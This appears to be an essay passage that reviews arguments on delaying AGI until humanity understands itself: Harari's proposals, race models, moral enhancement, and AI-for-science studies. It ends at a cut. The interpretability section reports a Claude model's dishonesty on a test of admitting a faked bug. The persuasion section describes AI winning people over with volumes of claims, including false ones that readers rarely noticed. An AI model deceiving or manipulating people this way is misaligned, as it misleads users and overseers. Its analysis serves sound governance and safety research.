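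### Harari's changing proposals

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made this argument since his 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an article adapted from the book, Harari (2018) warned that AI could make dictatorship more efficient. In the twentieth century nobody could process information fast enough to run a country well from one place, which is one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. Machine learning works better with more data, so a government that ignores privacy might train better systems than one that respects it.

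He also feared that AI would serve people's worst impulses. He proposed that for every dollar and minute spent on AI, people spend a dollar and a minute developing the human mind, especially its wisdom and compassion.

Finding the money would be the easier part. In a 2023 reply to Harari on Econlib, the economist Pierre Lemieux noted that training OpenAI's GPT-4 may have cost $100 million. The same sum would cover two thirds of the five-year brain-mapping plan that Marblestone and Payne proposed to Congress. But nobody knows how to make people wiser by spending money. Meditation, which Harari practises, is an obvious method to try. In 2018 Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled trials of its social effects and found no significant change in aggression or prejudice. Compassion rose, but only in trials where the meditation teacher had also co-written the study or where the comparison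 group did nothing.

Harari's later proposals rely less on inner development. In April 2023 he called for an agency to test AI products before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing, Harari (2025) said that people should build more trust in one another before they develop superintelligent AI. This is his strictest proposal because it specifies which should come first.

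By May 2026, Harari had softened his position. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), he says we will not be able to simply stop the development of AI. He wants a law that no AI system can be a legal person, so that none can open a bank account or run a company by itself. Ezra Klein, the journalist who interviewed him, points out that the law treats corporations as persons partly to hold them responsible, and might do the same with AI.

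A parliament could pass Harari's ban within a year, and anyone could check whether it had, while there is no comparable way to check whether people trust one another enough. But the ban would not make the people who own AI systems wiser or kinder.

### The paradox of trust

Harari says he routinely asks the people who lead AI development why they are moving so fast. Nearly all of them answer that they would rather be careful but cannot trust their competitors, and that the most ruthless people will dominate the world if everyone else slows down. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, and they say yes. He calls this the paradox of trust. Myszka's *Yuval Noah Harari on Artificial Intelligence* quotes an interview in which he describes the second answer as "almost insane". Only Harari has reported these conversations, so it is hard to know how the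 developers qualified their answers.

The answers do not contradict each other, because a developer can choose how to train an AI system but not what a rival wants. Similarly, an engineer can trust brakes she designed and tested and still be afraid of other drivers.

The developers' first answer depends on something like the second, because a ruthless company could use a superintelligence to dominate the world only if the superintelligence obeyed it. Someone who thought no superintelligence would obey anyone might still worry about a rival losing control of one, but not about the rival using it to rule.

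Harari replies to the point about design by defining AI as something that learns and changes by itself, so it may move away from what its designers intended. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records a story he told at Davos to illustrate this. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the Britons were weak and divided, and took the country. Harari admits that the story is partly myth. It also differs from AI development, because developers are relying on training to shape an AI system's goals, and Vortigern did not train his mercenaries or choose what they wanted. Harari's definition of AI does not settle whether training can give a system lasting goals, which is the alignment problem. Many people learn all their lives and still keep the values they had when they were young.

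The developers told Harari that it would be wiser to go slower and invest more in safety. If they are right, hurrying makes their own AI less trustworthy. Hurrying makes sense only if a rival's victory would be worse than the extra risk, and the people making that judgement stand to gain from hurrying.

Harari also argues that people have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI. That is true, but developers distrust their rivals because they know from experience how companies and governments behave. The more useful lesson from history is that people can cooperate without much trust. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Inspectors cannot yet check an AI system's goals with similar confidence.

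Societies can also become more trusting. Harari says that trust between humans is collapsing all over the world. The General Social Survey supports him for the United States, where the share of people who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. In Denmark, however, the political scientists Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen found that the share rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009, which they attribute largely to better state institutions and more education. This is good evidence that a country can build the trust Harari wants, but the rise took thirty years, and trust within a country does not make a Chinese laboratory trust an American one.

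Hostility between nations sometimes ends faster than that. Klein and Harari discuss how quickly many Germans went from supporting the Nazis to living as ordinary citizens of a democracy. But Harari says people let go of such beliefs "under certain conditions that we don't really know how to create".

There may not be enough time to follow the Danish example. In Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, Harari calls trust "the most important asset in the world" and thinks people are already shifting their trust from other humans to algorithms. He expects growing pressure to let AI run the financial system. If he is right, AI systems could hold a good deal of power before people have learned to trust one another.

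### Time to reflect

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik gives a more general reason for delay. In a race, each team builds whatever can win, even if it is much worse than what the team would ideally want. With more time, the teams could compromise on what AI should do and add safeguards. Tomasik thinks this would help people with very different values, including those who, like him, care most about preventing suffering.

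He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build AGI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but less than they actually did over the following centuries. He thinks these medieval AI builders would have made worse decisions than we would, and that our descendants might make better decisions than we would.

For Tomasik, what matters is how wise society is when AI arrives, not how fast it is becoming wiser. A simple model, which is not his, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI arrives once technology has advanced by *T* units, at a rate of *g* units a year. Society gains *a* units of wisdom with each year that passes, and *b* units with each unit of technology. The wisdom it gains before AI arrives is:

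Wisdom gained = *aT*/*g* + *bT*

The second part is the same however fast technology advances, so the speed matters only through the first. With invented values of 100 for *T* and 0.5 for *b*, the results are:

| | Slow progress (*g* = 2, AI in 50 years) | Fast progress (*g* = 5, AI in 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Society improves with time (*a* = 1) | 100 | 70 |
| Society gets worse with time (*a* = −1) | 0 | 30 |

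Waiting therefore helps if people tend to become wiser over time. Tomasik thinks history has moved almost steadily towards better institutions and social norms, though he allows that another cold war could reverse the trend. Harari is gloomier, and compares the liberal international order to a well-built house that nobody maintains any more. If he is right, delay alone would leave society less ready for AI, and waiting would help only if people repaired their institutions in the meantime.

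Besides faster social science, Tomasik suggests using the time for philosophy, a broader education for scientists, and international bodies that make cooperation on AI possible. He admits that much of this sounds like a graduation speech. He guesses that studying the philosophy of AI directly does more good per dollar, though not vastly more. He also warns that if only careful people delay, careless people will be more likely to build AI first.

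He also doesn't think greater wisdom always helps everyone. He gives the example of shelters that would let civilisation recover from a disaster. Tomasik probably opposes them, because the survivors' descendants might spread suffering through space. Suppose ten people work for shelters and one works against them, a difference of nine. If education raises those numbers to 1,000 and 100, the difference grows to 900, and the opponents are worse off than before.

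### Questions that AI will force

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries that even an obedient AI will make people face questions they cannot yet answer. They might have to decide how far to alter their own minds, whether every copy of a digital person gets a vote, and what to do with the resources of other planets. Some of these decisions could be permanent.

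AI could help with the thinking, but Dai doubts that people could tell whether the help was any good. A developer can test code that an AI system writes by running it. Nobody has a similar test for a philosophical argument, so the system's only feedback is whether people find its answers convincing. Learning to persuade them may be easier than making real progress. An AI could then lead people to adopt bad values without any intent to harm them.

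Dai would prefer to pause AI for decades. The philosopher William MacAskill also favours slowing down, but argues that short delays are worth the most. If each doubling of the time available adds the same value, stretching a burst of AI progress from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and should be much easier to achieve.

Dai replied that a good future may require people to solve several problems, not just one. He illustrated this with a formula for the chance of solving a single problem:

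*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

Suppose *f*(*x*) is the chance that people solve a problem after a pause of *x* years. The chance is 50 per cent with no pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and people must solve them all, the chance that they succeed is *f*(*x*)⁴.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
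|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

If there is one problem to solve, the first decade helps most. If there are four, the second decade helps slightly more than the first, so a short pause would miss much of the benefit. The formula assumes that success on one problem does not affect the others, and nobody knows how many problems there are. Its rate of progress also looks optimistic, since philosophers have been arguing about ethics for more than two thousand years.

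### Changing people first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that education alone will make people good enough in time. In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, they argue that human morality evolved in small groups, where people needed to care about those nearby and the near future. Modern technology lets a few people harm millions, and harm is generally easier to do than good. They conclude that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, to use alongside moral education.

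An invented example shows how hard this would be. Suppose a million people have the means to cause a global catastrophe, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent a year. If a treatment halved each person's chance, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would still be about 39 per cent. The treatment would have to work extremely well on nearly everyone, including people who don't want it.

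Nothing available comes close. One early hope was oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which an investor could send money to a stranger, who was free to keep it all. Thirteen of the 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect on trust.

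The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and suggest using the time to raise human intelligence. They hope that smarter people could solve problems that today's researchers cannot.

Persson and Savulescu had similarly warned that raising intelligence without improving morality would speed up science and put dangerous knowledge in more hands. A halt would reduce that danger while it lasted, but very clever people might be good at getting round it. Tomasik leaves open whether cognitive enhancement would make AI safer.

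The method closest to use is embryo selection. Parents who conceive by IVF could have a laboratory estimate each embryo's future IQ from its genes, and choose the embryo with the highest estimate. A rough formula for the average gain is:

Gain = *z* × 15 × *r*/√2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the genetic estimate and actual IQ. The √2 is there because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. With ten embryos, *z* is about 1.54, which is how far the best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 would give a gain of about 5 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic predictors then available would gain about 2.5 points.

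That is far from the improvement Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. An extra year at school seems to do about as much. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points. A high IQ also doesn't guarantee wisdom, and many clever people already work on making AI more powerful.

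A child conceived through selection in 2027 would be 27 in about 2055, so the halt would have to last nearly three decades to produce one generation of researchers. Breeding several generations of cells in the laboratory before any child was born might bring larger gains, but nobody can do this with human cells. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, if anyone found a safe way to make already able adults substantially cleverer.

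### Learning by living with it

The economist Friedrich Hayek's account of human history casts doubt on the idea that people can become wise enough for AI before they build it. Econlib quotes his claim that "mind and culture developed concurrently and not successively". In his account, markets, law and morals grew out of customs that groups stumbled on, rather than being designed by people who were already intelligent. Groups with useful customs prospered, and others copied them, often without knowing why the customs worked. Meanwhile, living by those customs shaped how people thought.

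A committee of wise people in 1900 could not have written good traffic laws for 2000, however well it understood human nature. If AI is similar, people will have to live with it before they learn which rules it needs.

Lemieux used Hayek's remark to suggest that artificial minds would take a long time to develop, a prediction that now looks wrong. But he shared some of Harari's worry. He described two races, one to discover the secrets of the universe, including how to create something like intelligence, and another to educate people well enough that tyrants and swindlers cannot fool them. He thought the future would be bleak if people won the first race before the second. He disagreed with Harari about the remedy because he expected a state that controlled AI to use it against disobedient citizens.

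Hayek's objection is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can work out the right institutions in advance, but a weaker reason to develop AI as fast as possible. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can copy somebody who did better. Cultural evolution is slow, and a society that has to change its customs every few months has little chance to find out which ones work. His argument fits best with introducing AI gradually, in different ways in different places.

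### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with governing new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Antena 3's *Yuval Harari spune că adevăratul orizont al AI este de 200 de ani* reports Yuval Harari's remark that engineers can test a technology for accidents, but could not have tested the steam engine's effects on culture and world politics in a laboratory. He thinks the same is true of AI, and that even if development stopped today, nobody would know what effects the existing systems will have. This counts against the idea that we can understand enough by studying ourselves first, because we can't learn some of what we need to know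 until people use the technology.

At Davos, he said that automated accounts have behaved like people on social media for at least a decade, and that anyone who objected should have acted ten years ago. He expects that in another ten years it will be too late to decide whether AI systems may act as persons in courts and financial markets.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. By that standard, Harari's proposed ban on AI personhood looks sensible. A parliament that refused to make AI systems legal persons could do so later, but if it granted them rights, it might struggle to take those rights back, because by then the systems could own companies and pay for political campaigns.

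The same standard favours great caution about superintelligence, because nobody could correct the mistake if a superintelligent system took control of the world.

### Who decides that humanity is ready

If AGI has to wait until people are wise enough, somebody has to decide when they are. People would disagree over the test, as they would over a test of whether scientists understand the mind. Governments would also disagree, and a government that was behind in AI might push for a later date, while one that was ahead might claim that it alone was wise enough to proceed.

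People have tried something like this before. After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under powers such as Britain and France, on the grounds that the inhabitants could not yet govern themselves. Those powers then had a large say in when the inhabitants were ready, and they stayed in charge as long as independence was delayed.

Another problem is that if people are too foolish to be trusted with AI, they may also be too foolish to judge who is wise or to design a treatment that makes others better. Persson and Savulescu's plan has this problem because it depends on today's people choosing and administering moral enhancement well.

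Here too, a narrower condition that outsiders can check would help. Supporters of waiting might require a treaty ratified by the main AI powers, inspectors with access to the largest data centres, and a law that makes a named person responsible for each AI system. Even foolish and quarrelsome governments could meet these conditions, much as two hostile superpowers managed to destroy some of their missiles.

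## Building AI as a way to understand people

Many scientists expect to learn what they need to know about minds by building them. The understanding-first argument assumes that people can learn this before they build any. The physicist Richard Feynman had "What I cannot create, I do not understand" written on his blackboard when he died in 1988.

People can create a thing without understanding it, as bakers did when they made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. People often quote Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" in favour of building AI, but it implies only that someone who understands a thing can create it.

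### Programs as theories of thought

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, deliberately built programs to explain how people think. In 1956, with Cliff Shaw, they had a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was also a theory of human problem solving. It worked roughly like this:

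1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an operation that would reduce the difference.
3. If the operation does not fit the situation yet, set a smaller goal of making it fit.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

Newell and Simon asked a student to think aloud while he solved logic problems, and compared his words with a record of their program's steps. Much of what he said matched the record, but he sometimes looked back and noticed a better move that he had missed, which the program could not do. The comparison showed them what their theory left out. A gap like this can go unnoticed in a theory written in ordinary prose, but running a program shows whether it takes the step.

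This worked because Newell and Simon had written every step themselves. Developers of a neural network write only the training procedure, so after they build the network, somebody still has to find out how it works.

### Predicting what people choose

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. The team wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, further to predict each choice.

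The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of its training. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each person's actual choice, the same measure that developers use to train language models. The average error was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 and 56 per cent for the others. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

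Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating a model's success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it works like the mind. Ptolemy's astronomy shows why this matters, because it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for more than a thousand years even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the centre.

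Other researchers have found differences between Centaur and people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while most people can remember about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted what the original participants had chosen. It had apparently learned some patterns in the answers without needing to understand the task.

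Centaur may be more useful for finding faults in other theories. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory did not, since those choices must follow some pattern that the theory had missed. They revised the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised theory was short enough for a person to read, so psychologists learned something about people from it rather than from Centaur's 70 billion weights.

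### Reading brains with AI

Neuroscientists also use AI to study the brain directly. Jain and Lichtman describe how neural networks have taken over most neuron tracing. One kind, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron, estimates which neighbouring points belong to the same cell, and spreads outwards until it has filled the cell. It learns from examples that people traced by hand.

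AI can also find details that people miss. Nils Eckstein and colleagues trained a network on electron microscope images of connections in a fly's brain to identify which of six chemical messengers each one released. The network was right for 87 per cent of individual connections. The team then worked out which visual features the network relied on, so that people could learn to see them too.

Jain and Lichtman argue that AI will change what it means to understand a brain, because it could produce models that pass their tests of simulation and prediction. They suggest that AI could estimate what a wiring map leaves out, such as the strength of each connection, by learning from tissue where researchers have both mapped the wiring and recorded some of the activity.

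Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did something similar for a fly's vision in 2024, but without using recordings. They built a network with the same wiring as 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, then set the unknown connection strengths by training it to detect motion in videos. The simulated cells responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

This network is better evidence than Centaur for learning by building, because each part stands for a real type of cell and researchers can check it against the fly. But the team already knew that these cells detect motion, and nobody can describe what most of the human cortex does so simply. Jain and Lichtman also expect brain wiring to inspire more powerful AI, so this research carries the risk that worries the critic of partial brain emulation.

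### A workspace inside a language model

Global neuronal workspace theory links consciousness to information that the brain broadcasts widely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for something comparable in its AI model Claude.

They started with what the model was ready to talk about. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a tiny change in its activity would affect the final layer, which determines the words the model produces. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

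*J* = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in this layer)

The average picks out what the model could say in many situations, rather than what it is saying in one. Combining *J* with the model's vocabulary gives a pattern of activity for each token. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space, which accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

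In one test, researchers told Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space, though Claude wrote neither. In another test, the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, but it continued the passage in Spanish. It therefore seems to have used the J-space to answer questions about the language but not to write in it. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space altogether, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

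They also tested whether changing activity outside the J-space would work as well. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to switch its answer to another. Changing the part of a concept inside the J-space put the new answer among the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials. Changing the much larger part outside it did so on only 5 per cent.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, calls the finding a landmark but lists important differences between Claude and the brain. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, while Claude's network passes information forward once for each token. People can usually keep three or four items in mind, while the J-space can hold about 25 active words, though later analysis suggested that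 these words express only about six separate ideas. Nobody has fully demonstrated ignition in Claude. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights.

Some of the results may reflect the method. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours patterns according to the product of three quantities:

Strength = size of effect × steadiness across tokens × consistency across contexts

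A pattern that scores highly on all three can account for almost any share of the network's activity, so the J-space's small share is weak evidence that it is a bottleneck like the one in the theory. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has a workspace.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is harsher. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". A newsletter, *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, quotes his complaint that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most requirements for a workspace except those that naturally come with the ability to report. He is right that they built the ability to report into their search. But they could still have found that Claude used quite different activity for silent reasoning, and they did not. They also say that they take no position on whether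 Claude has experiences.

The finding suggests that a workspace-like arrangement is useful to a system that has to reason and report on its reasoning. It does not show that the human brain has one, nor does it change the Cogitate results that counted against workspace theory. But researchers can replace a thought in Claude, watch what happens, and then look for the same pattern in people. Dehaene and Naccache say that replacing a thought in this way remains a dream for neuroscientists.

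The work also lends some support to the understanding-first argument. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model to explain its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked. On a test of whether it would admit to faking a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. When the researchers removed the ethical concepts that training had added to the J-space, the score rose back to 0.22. An unproven theory of the human mind thus helped them make an AI system more honest. However, they warn that a bad habit could become automatic and never show up in the J-space.

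### Learning without building AGI

These studies suggest that a pause in AI would slow our learning about ourselves less than people who favour building first suppose. Centaur uses a model from 2024, and Gurnee and colleagues did most of their work on one from 2025, both well behind today's best systems. Researchers could spend years studying existing models during a ban on training more powerful ones.

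The argument for building first is stronger if AGI would do the neuroscience itself, much faster than people can. But then people would have to build the first AGI safely without the knowledge that this neuroscience would produce.

### AI tools for judgement and cooperation

AI might also supply some of the wisdom that Harari thinks people lack. In 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed speeding up particular uses of AI. Some, such as tools for forecasting and checking arguments, would improve judgement. Others would help people cooperate, for example by negotiating agreements or verifying that each side keeps them. A third group would directly address dangers such as pandemics and misaligned AI.

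This is differential technological development applied within AI. Developers could collect the training data a useful tool needs, pay for its computing time, or design it so that officials will use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small head start could matter when AI is advancing quickly. A tool for verifying treaties is much more useful if it arrives a year before the systems the treaty covers than a year after.

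Some evidence suggests that such tools can work. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised them in response to members' criticisms. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and strangers discussing policy have much less at stake than governments negotiating over AI.

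A better negotiating tool could also help companies fix prices, and a better forecasting tool could help an army choose when to attack. Wei Dai's worry about philosophical advice also applies to tools for judgement.

### Knowledge used against people

Knowing how minds work has long helped people exploit others. Psychologists found that animals press a lever most persistently when the rewards are unpredictable, and slot machines pay out in much the same way. A company with a better version of Centaur could test thousands of sales pitches on simulated customers before trying the best one on real people.

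Harari calls the extreme case "hacking" humans, by which he means knowing people better than they know themselves and using it to control them. At Davos in 2020 he expressed the danger as a formula:

Ability to hack humans = biological knowledge × computing power × data

If he is right, studying the mind before building AI could make people less safe, because it would increase one of the three factors. Since the formula multiplies those factors, ignorance of biology would also offer some protection, though a large study of persuasion suggests that it offers less than the formula implies.

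*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did.

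| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, researched them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

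The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, it made about 12 factual claims in each conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

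The AI did not need a theory of the brain for this. It did use some psychology, because earlier experiments had found that relying on information worked best, and the researchers told it to do that. But restricting neuroscience would not have removed that advantage.

Harari's word "hacking" is still too strong for these results. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and a friend or a doctor might have done better than the AI. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add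 up.

Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. This is a serious problem for Forethought's proposal, because people can't safely rely on an AI for better judgement if they can't tell when it is misleading them. Developers would have to check the accuracy of such tools before release. Governments could also require political chatbots to write at human length and speed, which removed their advantage over coached debaters in this study.

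## Whether a race leaves room to wait

Suppose everyone who builds AI agreed that humanity should understand itself better before anyone builds AGI. A company that acted on this by itself could still make the world more dangerous. The race objection goes like this:

1. A developer that waits stands still while its rivals' systems improve.
2. The developers most willing to wait are probably the ones that worry most about the danger.
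3. If they wait and the others do not, a less careful developer takes the lead.
4. AGI then arrives at about the same time as before, with fewer precautions.

Waiting therefore works only if rivals wait too. The objection applies even to people who dislike the race, as the developers in Harari's paradox of trust say they do. The Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, as writing that many safety researchers feel their companies "are trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

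### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the objection into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

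A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader if:

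*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it is:

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1

Under the paper's formula, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 at an enmity of 1, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 at that enmity, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the runner-up and letting the leader win would be worth 0.4, so the runner-up would cut its precautions and race.

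In this model, whoever is ahead can give up some of their lead to make their work safer. Halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead, which is useful because governments can sometimes reduce enmity when they cannot change who is ahead.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to the average risk of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
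|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know how any team is doing, including their own. Once they know where they stand, a weak team has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader with a rival close behind.

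Real AI companies know roughly how good their own systems are, so the practical question is whether they should also tell their rivals. In the model, neither choice is always safer. In the table, the risk with openness is never higher than with secrecy and is sometimes lower. But if *μ* were 2, so that skill mattered more and cutting precautions mattered less, two teams with an enmity of 1 would face a 33 per cent risk with secrecy and 42 per cent with openness.

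More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues mention several simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, everyone knows how safe a given choice is, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium without reacting to one another over time. The model also has no regulator, and one team's safety research never helps another. Most importantly for the question of waiting, no team can decide not to build. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show whether people could call off the race.

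### When nobody has to build

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, describes games in which the players can refuse to build. In one of them, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI system, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything is destroyed and both lose 10 units. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 units from the other. The first player's average results are:

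| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If each expects the other to hold back, neither gains by racing ahead, so they need to reassure each other but do not need to enforce an agreement.

With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never if it is above 90 per cent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity. At that level her game becomes an ordinary arms race. However, she made up the payoffs, and a loss of 10 units is low for human extinction when building AI is a loss of 1. If extinction were a loss of 100 units, the lower threshold would fall from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent, and some of the researchers' estimates would be high enough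 to make restraint stable.

She also tried a more complicated model in which safety research spreads. The rival puts all its effort into winning. If the player switches from no safety work to full safety work, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, but half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. With the numbers she chose, the player should still switch, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This contradicts the idea that a careful developer must stay in front. But the result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace herself says the models probably aren't very good.

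One side can win an ordinary arms race, but Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself may win an AI race. Someone who expects that outcome has no reason to race, whatever rivals do. Most people who run AI companies evidently either do not expect it or think they can prevent it.

### Technologies that people held back

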